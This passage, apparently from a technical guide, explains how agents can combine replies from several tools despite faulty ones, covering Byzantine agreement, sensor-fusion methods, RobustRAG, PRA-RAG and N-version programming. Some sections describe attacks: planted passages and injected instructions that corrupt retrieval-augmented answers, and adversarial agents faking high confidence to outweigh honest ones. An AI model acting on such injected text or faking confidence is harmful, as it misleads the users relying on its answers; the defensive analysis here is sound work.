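These counts guarantee the right result if at most f tools are faulty, but they don't show how likely that is. For accidental errors, a designer can estimate this from the tools' error rates. Suppose three tools answer a yes/no question, such as whether the camera is in stock, and each is independently wrong with probability p = 10 percent. Exactly two tools are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), or 2.7 percent, and all three are wrong with probability p³, or 0.1 percent. The majority is therefore wrong, and the assumption f = 1 fails, with probability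 3p² − 2p³, or 2.8 percent.

Under the same assumptions, the majority of five tools is wrong 0.9 percent of the time, and the majority of seven 0.3 percent. Even with voting, errors can add up over a long task. If an agent has to get 20 such questions right, it fails 88 percent of the time with one tool and 43 percent of the time with voting among three.

An agent that uses two tools and stops when they disagree gives even fewer wrong answers than one that takes the majority of three. Both tools are wrong only 1 percent of the time, but they disagree 18 percent of the time, which leaves the agent without an answer. Which design is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

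Yes/no questions are in one respect the hardest case for voting, because any two wrong tools give the same answer. Wrong prices often differ. If each wrong tool picks at random from ten false prices, two or more of the three tools return the same false price only about 0.3 percent of the time. When two tools are wrong, usually no price gets two votes, so the harness can detect the error.

None of this helps much against an attacker. Someone who controls two of the three tools can make them return the same false price every time, or only when the agent is about to place a large order. A low average error rate in the past is weak evidence about that risk. The formula also holds only if the tools' errors are independent. If all three tools copy the same stock record, the majority is wrong as often as the record is. Even with independent errors, voting makes the result worse when each tool is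 usually wrong. If each is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

### When several agents must agree

The number of tools needed goes up again when several agents have to act on the same answer. Suppose one agent orders the camera and another reserves the money for it. A faulty tool can give the first agent a price of $400 and the second a price of $350. The agents can compare the prices they received, but an agent may be faulty too.

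This is the Byzantine generals problem, in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. They show that three generals can't meet both conditions if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned.

In one, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.

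In the other scenario, the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

In the camera example, the price tool is the commander and the two agents are the lieutenants. Before *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, people generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor, according to the paper's publication page.

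The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Agreement therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues also prove that the same limit applies if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, so letting the two agents settle on prices within a dollar of each other would not help.

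Four generals can agree on an order despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each then takes the majority of his three values. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants all have the same three values and apply the same rule, so they still agree. This takes nine messages. Handling two traitors takes seven generals and, with the same method, 156 messages.

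Signatures remove the ambiguity, because a lieutenant can't misreport the commander's signed orders without the others noticing. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number. But the signatures establish only what the commander said. If a group takes a majority vote on its members' own answers, the honest members must still outnumber the faulty ones.

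### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov turned this theory into a protocol fast enough for ordinary use. They used it to build a file service that was only 3 percent slower than a standard unreplicated one. The service runs on 3f + 1 replicas, which are copies of a server that start in the same state. A client sends a request to one replica, called the primary, which proposes a place for it in the order of requests. The replicas agree on the order, carry out the request and reply directly to the client. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest.

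The client follows the same rule as the harness does for prices. The extra replicas are needed because requests can change the stored data. If one request sets a price to $400 and another sets it to $420, honest replicas that process them in different orders end up with different prices. A faulty primary might try to cause this by proposing different orders to different replicas. To prevent it, a replica goes ahead only when 2f + 1 replicas, including itself, support the same order. Any two groups of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest and would not support two conflicting orders.

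Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, use one group of servers to put requests in order and another to carry them out. The first group still needs 3f + 1 servers to tolerate up to f faulty ones, but these can all run the same general-purpose software. The second needs only 2g + 1 servers to tolerate up to g faulty ones, and the client waits for g + 1 matching replies. Needing fewer servers in the second group matters because they are the expensive ones, especially if a separate team has to write the software for each.

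An agent that only reads from its tools needs no agreement on the order of requests, so it resembles the client in this design, and its tools resemble the 2g + 1 servers. Some work on AI safety starts from the larger classical requirement of 3f + 1. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025), for example, cites that requirement and treats unreliable AI components as Byzantine nodes. Agreement among components without signatures does require 3f + 1 of them, but a single harness that can wait for its tools needs f fewer.

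Every extra replica that sees a request is another place from which private data can leak, and voting doesn't prevent this. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants the data only has to break into the weakest replica. An agent that sends a patient's details to three tools instead of one takes the same risk.

A group of language models can fail to agree even when it has enough members. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of LLM agents try to agree on a number when none of them preferred any particular number. The groups did not agree reliably even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) also found that prompted agents failed to agree in settings where theory guarantees that a working algorithm exists. That guarantee applies only when the algorithm is followed,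 so it is safer to put the voting rule in ordinary code than to ask the models to negotiate.

### Can a group survive six faulty agents out of seven?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report results that seem to break all these limits. Their method, CP-WBFT, weights each agent's answer by a measure of confidence. In some tests, a group of seven LLM agents answered every question correctly even though six of them (85.7 percent) were Byzantine.

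The Byzantine agents in these tests were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In one version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one often did not. Even so, in the maths test where all the agents could communicate with each other, 70 percent of the individual answers were correct before they communicated. That is about five out of seven, so a simple majority vote would probably have done well too.

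A second version, with two Llama models, did test whether a correct minority could overrule the majority. Only one agent in seven was right at the start, yet the group's final answer was correct on all ten questions in both maths and safety. CP-WBFT can do this because it puts confidence ahead of the number of votes. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

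The two versions measure confidence differently. Each GPT agent states a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. For each Llama agent, a simple classifier estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues trained it on examples labelled as correct or incorrect, and it was about 85 percent accurate on new maths problems. The classifier was much more useful than the stated numbers. The group that relied on stated confidence got only 30 percent of the safety questions right when every agent was connected.

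The 2f + 1 limit applies when the voter has only the replies and a faulty tool can put anything in its reply. The classifier gives CP-WBFT a second source of information, which the faulty agents in these tests did not manipulate. The classifier works like an imperfect signature check. With perfect signatures, an agent needs f + 1 tools, which is seven for f = 6, the number in the experiment. The result fits the theory, but ten questions are too few to show how reliable the method is, because a method that is right 85 percent of the time would get all ten right about one time in five.

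Few agents could use such a classifier on their tools, because outside services don't normally share their models' activations. If a service reported its own confidence instead, a faulty one could report any value.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* by running CP-WBFT with stated confidence and having the adversarial agents always report a confidence of 1.0. In one test on the AIME 2025 maths competition, the group had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. Before the agents communicated, 62 percent of their individual answers were correct. When every agent could communicate with every other, the group's final accuracy was zero.

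In another test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from the HMMT competition. All four began with the right answer to every problem, so a plain majority vote would have scored 100 percent. CP-WBFT scored 10 percent because its confidence weighting let the adversaries outweigh the honest majority.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent writes an answer and uses its own model to score it between 0 and 1. The agent then scores the answers it receives from its neighbours in the same way. Of those that score lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a limit of F, and revises its answer in light of the rest. In the experiments, the agents repeated this for six rounds.

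The method is for agents that communicate only with their neighbours in a network, so its limit F is the maximum number of faulty neighbours any reliable agent may have. The network must also be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Every agent then still has at least one neighbour to listen to after discarding F answers, and the network doesn't split into parts that can't influence each other.

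This condition also requires at least 2F + 1 agents. With only 2F, one could divide them into two groups of F. No agent would then have more than F neighbours outside its group, so the network would not be (F + 1)-robust. The experiments with seven agents used F = 3, the largest value this limit allows.

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than CP-WBFT against false confidence, scoring 77 to 83 percent on AIME and 93 percent on HMMT. But the network condition guarantees only that an agent never keeps an answer that scores below the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Whether the answers it keeps are true depends on how well its model judges answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct ones. They also tested only one kind of attack, in which the adversaries repeated a weaker model's answers. An adversary that wrote persuasive false arguments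 might do more damage, because a language model does the scoring.

When an agent's harness receives every reply, counting votes is simpler than running Self-Anchored Consensus and can be more accurate. With seven agents and six rounds, Self-Anchored Consensus makes 91 model calls, and it scored 93 percent on the HMMT problems. A majority vote on the seven initial answers would have needed seven calls and scored 100 percent.

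## How can answers be combined when honest tools differ?

Counting identical answers works for the camera's list price because every honest tool returns exactly $400, but honest tools give different answers to many other questions. Suppose an agent queries four services for the height of a river. One took its reading a minute ago, another took its reading 15 minutes ago, a third rounds to the nearest five centimetres, and the fourth reports in feet. The replies might be 101, 102, 100 and 3.31. No two match, so a rule that needs f + 1 identical replies gives no answer.

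Correct answers can also differ in wording. "Mount Everest", "Everest is the highest" and "Sagarmatha" all correctly identify the highest mountain. Some questions have several correct answers. If an agent asks three tools for a flight from Madrid to Rome before noon, each may correctly return a different flight.

The harness can remove some of these differences before it compares the answers. For example, it can convert feet to centimetres if the tool states its units. The agent can also ask more narrowly, requesting the manufacturer's list price in US dollars before tax instead of "the price". For the flights, it can ask each tool for the full list of morning departures and vote on each flight separately.

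Honest tools' answers usually still differ in rounding and timing. arc42's *N-Version Redundancy*, a guide for software architects, recommends a tolerance band, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than a set amount. This can leave it unclear which answers belong together. With a tolerance of 1 cm, 100 cm matches 101 cm and 101 cm matches 102 cm, but 100 cm does not match 102 cm. A wider band would put all three in one group, but it would also admit more false values.

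### The consistent comparison problem

A tolerance band helps little if the tools turn their numbers into decisions before replying. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nothing can guarantee that separately written programs reach the same result when they compare numbers calculated with finite precision. Correct programs may return completely different outputs even when the problem seems to have only one solution.

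For example, suppose two programs work out the postage for a parcel of three items weighing 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kilograms. Parcels of up to 0.6 kilograms cost $5, and heavier ones cost $9. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a program that adds the weights from lightest to heaviest gets 0.6000000000000001 and charges $9. A program that adds them from heaviest to lightest gets 0.6 and charges $5. A difference in the sixteenth decimal place therefore changes the price by $4.

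Exact arithmetic would settle this case in favour of $5, but real scales are never exact. Rounding the totals to the nearest gram doesn't solve the problem either, because two almost equal totals can fall on opposite sides of a half gram and round in different directions.

If a third program is faulty and charges $2, the voter has three different prices and no majority, although only one program has failed. Brilliant and colleagues warn that a system may be unable to reach consensus even when none of its versions has failed.

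An agent can often avoid the problem by asking its tools for the number instead of the decision. If they report the weight, the harness can combine their reports and compare the result with the limit once. The weight may still be too uncertain to show whether it is over the limit, and the designer then has to decide which mistake would be worse. In Marzullo's examples from a chemical plant, a relief valve should open if any pressure in the uncertain range is above the maximum, because opening it unnecessarily is better than risking an explosion, but the plant should add a catalyst only if every pressure in the range is above the minimum.

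### The median and the trimmed mean

Suppose the four river services each report a range instead of a single number. The width of each range depends on the accuracy of the gauge and the age of the reading. If a gauge accurate to within one centimetre showed 100 centimetres ten minutes ago, and the river never rises or falls by more than six centimetres an hour, the level is now between 98 and 102 centimetres. The four reports are [98, 102], [99, 103], [100, 104] and [150, 154], and at most one service is faulty.

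The simplest way to combine them is to average their midpoints, which are 100, 101, 102 and 152. The mean is 113.75, which lies outside all four ranges. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* that one faulty input can shift a plain average by any amount. If the fourth service had reported a midpoint of a million, the mean would have been about 250,000.

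The median is the middle value in order of size, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of values. Here it is 101.5. If fewer than half of the values are faulty, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

The trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Ao and colleagues describe an algorithm for reaching approximate agreement that begins this way. With f = 1, the harness discards 100 and 152 and averages 101 and 102, which again gives 101.5. No remaining value can be higher than every honest one. If one were, it and the f values discarded above it would all be faulty, for a total of f + 1. The same argument applies at the low end.

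A faulty service can still have a small effect. If the honest midpoints are 100, 101 and 102, the fourth service can move the trimmed mean only between 100.5 and 101.5. Trimming leaves only the median when there are 2f + 1 tools, but with more tools it leaves several values, and averaging them helps cancel out the honest tools' random errors.

### Marzullo's interval method

The median and trimmed mean of the midpoints ignore what the services report about their own precision. Marzullo's method uses it, and returns a range that must contain the true level if at most f reports are wrong. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, describes a simple way to calculate it:

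1. Sort the ends of all the ranges from lowest to highest, and start a count at zero.
2. Move up the list, adding one at each lower end and subtracting one at each upper end. The count shows how many ranges cover the current value.
3. The first value at which the count reaches n − f is the lower end of the result.
4. Find the upper end in the same way, working down from the highest value.

In the river example, n − f is 3. From the bottom up, the count reaches 1 at 98, 2 at 99 and 3 at 100. From the top down, it reaches 1 at 154, returns to 0 at 150, then reaches 1 at 104, 2 at 103 and 3 at 102. The result is [100, 102], half as wide as any of the four reports.

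The result must contain the true level because every correct range contains it, and at least n − f ranges are correct. Rushby checked this argument with PVS, a program for verifying proofs. The method can also identify some faulty tools. A range that doesn't overlap the result must be wrong, so the service that reported [150, 154] is faulty.

The method always returns a single unbroken range, so its result can include values that can't be right. Suppose three tools report [90, 96], [94, 106] and [104, 110], and at most one is wrong. The true value must be in [94, 96] or [104, 106], because only those values fall within two of the reported ranges. The method returns [94, 106], which also includes the impossible values between 96 and 104.

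### When a tool misstates its own precision

A tool may exaggerate its uncertainty. If the fourth river service reports [0, 1000], the result widens from [100, 102] to [99, 103], which is still no wider than an honest report. If the only other reports are the honest [98, 102] and [100, 104], the result is [98, 104], which is wider than either of them.

Marzullo proves two limits on how much a faulty tool can widen the result:

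- If f is less than n/2, the result is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest report. That report may come from a faulty tool, so the limit is useful mainly when the harness rejects reports that are too wide.
- If f is less than n/3, the result is no wider than the (f + 1)th narrowest honest report. With one possible fault, this takes four tools.

These limits apply only to the result's width. The result contains the true level whenever at most f reports are wrong, even if f is half of n or more, though in that case it may be wider than every report. When f is less than n/2, each end of the result also lies inside at least one honest report, so one extremely wide range can't make the result arbitrarily wide, even with only three tools.

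Overstated precision does more damage. A service that reports [100, 100.5] when the level is 101 is only slightly off, but the method has to count it as faulty. If the first three services narrow their ranges to [100, 100.5], [101, 101.5] and [102, 102.5], no value falls within three of the reported ranges and the method returns nothing. The harness can then detect that its assumption about f was wrong. But if several tools make similar mistakes, their narrow ranges may overlap in the wrong place, and the harness cannot detect this from the replies.

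Many tools return a bare number, so the designer has to choose the width of the interval around it, perhaps from a record of the tool's past errors. If the interval is too narrow, it can miss the true value, and an honest tool then counts as faulty.

### Sudden jumps and single numbers

A small change in one report can shift Marzullo's result abruptly. If the fourth river service reports [103.1, 107.1], the result is [100, 102]. If it reports [103, 107], its range touches another that ends at 103, and the upper end of the result jumps from 102 to 103. Rushby warns that a jump like this could send a "thump" through a control system to the machinery. An agent that issues a flood warning at 102.5 centimetres might switch the warning on and off because of tiny changes in one service's reports.

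Rushby recommends a rule by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids such jumps. Its result runs from the (f + 1)th highest lower end to the (f + 1)th lowest upper end. In the river example, the result is [100, 103] whether the fourth report is [150, 154], [103.1, 107.1] or [103, 107]. The drawback is that the result is sometimes wider than Marzullo's, which it always contains.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm adds a single best estimate to Marzullo's range. It divides the values into regions by how many reports cover them and discards regions covered by fewer than n − f reports. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each by the number of reports that cover it. In the river example, only the region [100, 102] remains, so the estimate is 101.

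Ao and colleagues give an example with more regions, in which one of five sensors may be faulty. The sensors report the ranges [0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5] and [2.7, 6.7]. Four ranges cover [1.5, 2.7], all five cover [2.7, 2.8], and four cover [2.8, 3.2]. Weighting the midpoints of these regions by the number of ranges covering them gives an estimate of (4 × 2.1 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.0)/13, or about 2.63. The combined range is [1.5, 3.2], the same as Marzullo's.

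The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm has a proven advantage when a faulty sensor sends different values to several readers: it helps them agree. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, note that it improves on Marzullo's worst case for such disagreement. By Ao and colleagues' formula, with four sensors and one fault, the largest possible disagreement is 70 percent of the limit for Marzullo's method. A single harness has no other reader to agree with, so it gains only a convenient number. The midpoint of Marzullo's range also provides one, with the smallest possible worst-case error. In the five-sensor example, the midpoint is 2.35 and can be wrong by at most 0.85, while the Brooks–Iyengar estimate can be wrong by up to 1.13.

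The methods give these results for the four river reports:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the midpoints | 113.75 |
| Median of the midpoints | 101.5 |
| Trimmed mean of the midpoints | 101.5 |
| Marzullo | [100, 102] |
| Schmid and Schossmaier | [100, 103] |
| Brooks–Iyengar | 101, in the range [100, 102] |

For an agent with one harness, the median is a good default when tools return bare numbers, and Marzullo's method is better when they return credible ranges. Both make sense only for quantities. If three tools each name a different flight, for example, the median of the flight numbers is a meaningless way to choose between them.

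### Voting on text

The most reliable way to vote on text answers is to convert them into a form the harness can compare exactly. The agent can ask for a date as year, month and day, a country as its two-letter code, or a choice from a list of options. Ordinary code can then count the votes.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that restricting the possible answers helps. The researchers tested a voting method called RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, with one hostile passage among ten search results. Using the model Mistral 7B, they could guarantee correct answers to 71 percent of the multiple-choice questions but at most 38 percent of those needing a short written answer. Multiple-choice questions are also easier, but the gap in accuracy was much smaller without an attack, with 81 percent correct on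 multiple-choice questions and 71 percent on written answers using the better of the two methods for them.

When the possible answers can't be listed in advance, the harness can group replies by meaning. A language model compares the answers in pairs and judges whether they mean the same thing, and the harness chooses the largest group. Like a tolerance band, this method can match one answer to two others that don't match each other. For example, "Paris" may match both "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas". If the harness merges every matching pair, one vague reply can put a true answer and a false one in the same group. Counting each answer's matches separately is safer.

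A simpler design gives all the replies to one language model and asks it for the consensus, but that model becomes a single point of failure. arc42 warns that a faulty voter "corrupts every decision", and recommends keeping the voter simple and verifying it separately. In the earlier example of three tools answering a yes/no question, a correctly counted majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If the model that reads the replies reports the wrong side of the vote 5 percent of the time, the final error rate is about 7.5 percent. Adding more tools can reduce this rate, but not below 5 percent.

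A hostile reply can also influence the model directly. If the model reads all the replies together, a hostile one can change how it judges the rest. Having the model compare only pairs of short answers, with ordinary code doing the counting, limits a hostile reply's effect to the comparisons that include it.

### Why results must be isolated before the vote

Majority voting assumes that each faulty tool controls only its own vote. That assumption fails when a model reads every result in one prompt. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an attack called CorruptRAG, in which a single planted text labels the correct answer as outdated and presents a false one as the latest. The honest texts are still in the prompt, but the planted text gives the model a reason to ignore them.

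Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of one hostile text on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a model as evidence. With the top ten Google Search results in one prompt, Mistral 7B answered 69 percent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 5 percent when one passage contained an injected instruction and to 16 percent when one contained false information, even though the prompt still included up to nine honest passages.

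The harness can prevent this by giving each result to the model in a separate call. A hostile passage then corrupts only the answer based on it, and the harness can combine the answers by vote. Calls that read untrusted text also need to run without access to other tools, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the model send an email before any vote.

### RobustRAG

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the origin of this "isolate-then-aggregate" approach. Its main version works on keywords:

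1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups. In the main tests, each of the ten passages is a group of its own.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, using only that group, or replies "I don't know". The system ignores those replies.
3. Ordinary code extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a hostile passage can't gain votes by repeating it.
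4. The system keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and discards the rest.
5. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers to be kept, though three appearances are always enough. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs two appearances, so a single hostile passage can't add a new keyword. If only five do, one appearance is enough and this protection is lost. The method's robustness therefore depends on how many passages produce an answer as well as how many are hostile.

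Trying out attacks can't rule out a cleverer one, so Xiang and colleagues also work out, for each test question, every final answer that an attacker could cause by planting a given number of passages. Suppose the final prompt includes only words that appear in at least two passages' answers. Of the answers from nine honest passages, seven contain "Everest", one contains "Himalaya" and none contains "Fuji". One hostile passage could add a second "Himalaya", but it couldn't remove "Everest" or bring "Fuji" up to two. The final prompt therefore contains either "Everest" alone or both "Everest" and "Himalaya". If the model answers correctly in both cases, no single planted passage can make it answer wrongly.

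With Mistral 7B, this guarantee covered 38 percent of the RealtimeQA questions and 26 percent of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The system did better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. On RealtimeQA, it answered 72 percent of the questions correctly under both the injected instructions and the false information, though it still gave the attacker's chosen answer to 15 percent. The guarantee covers fewer questions as the number of hostile passages grows, and none when five of the ten are hostile.

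The guarantee is a way to test the method, but a working agent can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe. The calculation requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest, and the agent has neither.

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a whole paragraph. RobustRAG's other version combines the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) separately for each passage, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so a hostile passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the token that the model would choose without any passages. This method requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

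Processing passages separately makes it harder to combine facts. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to answer where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each. Grouping more passages together also helps, but one hostile passage then corrupts a larger share of the answers. In their tests, the extra calls made RobustRAG 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG. The increase was less than tenfold because each call processes only one short passage.

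### PRA-RAG

PRA-RAG chooses among the passages before the model answers the question. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. From eight retrieved passages, it forms all 56 possible sets of three. For each set, it finds the smallest distance within which more than half of the sets lie, and it picks the set with the shortest such distance as the most central. It then averages the embeddings of the three passages in that set, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the model.

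The proof requires that most sets contain no hostile passage. If one of the eight passages is hostile, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. If two are hostile, only 20 are clean, and the proof no longer applies. An ordinary majority vote among eight passages could withstand three hostile ones if all the honest passages gave the same answer.

Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with RobustRAG's keyword version, using eight passages, one of which contained false information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

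| Questions | RobustRAG, Mistral 7B | PRA-RAG, Mistral 7B | RobustRAG, Vicuna 7B | PRA-RAG, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| MS-MARCO | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| HotpotQA | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

PRA-RAG resisted the attack better than RobustRAG in all six comparisons, but with Mistral it gave fewer correct answers on all three datasets. It was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question with Mistral, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. The number of possible passage sets grows quickly with the number of passages, so for larger collections PRA-RAG examines a random sample of 200 sets.

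PRA-RAG's mathematical guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far hostile passages can move the chosen embedding, but this doesn't show that the model's answer will be correct. The limit is also loose. With Mistral, it averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 radians under attack, depending on the test. Two embeddings at a right angle, or 1.57 radians, have a similarity of zero by the measure PRA-RAG uses.

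To prove that the method selects a clean set, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that clean sets lie close together and that any set with a hostile passage lies outside their cluster. These assumptions may fail for the small factual errors that matter most to an agent. A passage that gives the camera's price as $350 could have almost the same embedding as one that gives it as $400. But the method sometimes works where the proof does not apply. With four hostile passages among twenty, fewer than half of the sets are clean, yet the attack succeeded in at most 3 percent of cases.

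For prices, dates and measurements, an agent can avoid this difficulty by extracting the value from each result separately and combining the values with ordinary code. RobustRAG's approach suits short text answers that have no standard form, if there are enough independent results to outvote the hostile ones. PRA-RAG is harder to use with tools because it needs a model that accepts embeddings as input. For the closed GPT models, Tan and colleagues had to turn the averaged embedding back into text with a separate open model. They designed PRA-RAG mainly to counter false information and largely do not address injected instructions.

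## Do separately built tools fail on different inputs?

The voting methods described so far work only if enough tools are right on the same query. Voting among three tools reduces errors as much as calculated earlier only if the tools fail independently, meaning that one tool's failure on a query does not change the chance that another fails on it.

N-version programming began with the hope that programs written by separate teams would fail nearly independently. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million. Civil aviation rules in effect limit catastrophic failures of flight control software to one in a billion hours, and testing can't establish that a program meets this limit. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, 99 percent confidence that a program fails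 at most once in 10,000 uses takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the reliability required. Multiplying the failure rates of several ordinary programs would require far less testing, but it works only if their failures are independent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone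 and were told not to discuss the project.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 yes/no results per input with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of the 241 results was wrong.

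The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 percent, and the worst program's rate was just under 1 percent. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The difference from the expected number is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

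Failures in separately built programs could be strongly correlated. In one pair, a version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably not have failed on any of the same inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and they thought none of the shared faults occurred because it was unclear.

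### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped found N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a disciplined development process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and Lyu also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams used six programming languages and produced very few identical faults.

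In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of Kelly's experiments the average failure rate was 27 percent, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. The 200 tests were only an entrance check after the students had done their own testing. The six-language experiment had counted identical faults but had not measured how often the programs failed together, and two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. That experiment's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

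The best evidence in the reply is a later NASA-led study, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. It covered 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was one of the researchers. The objection about students is harder to settle because the university experiments all used them. Knight and Leveson could cite only one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with none.

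Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. If most versions fail but return different wrong answers, the voter can detect that no answer has a majority, so the system doesn't return a false result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns nothing has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but many agents can stop and ask a person, so Joseph's distinction matters for them.

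*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a reason to think that the anti-missile program exaggerates the problem. The program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so an error in one condition has no effect when another condition is true. On inputs where all the other conditions are false, errors in every version show up together. Failures can therefore coincide even if the underlying errors are independent, and Bishop's analysis suggests that this could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times more common. However, the NASA programs had little of this logic, and a vote among three of them still failed about a quarter as often as a single version.

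### Why working separately is not enough

Keeping programmers apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but they may still find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a simple model of this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the versions that programmers might write to a specification and defined θ(x), the difficulty of input x, as the share of those versions that fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a random version fails on a random input.

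Now choose two versions at random. Because the programmers worked separately, the versions fail independently on any one given input x, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

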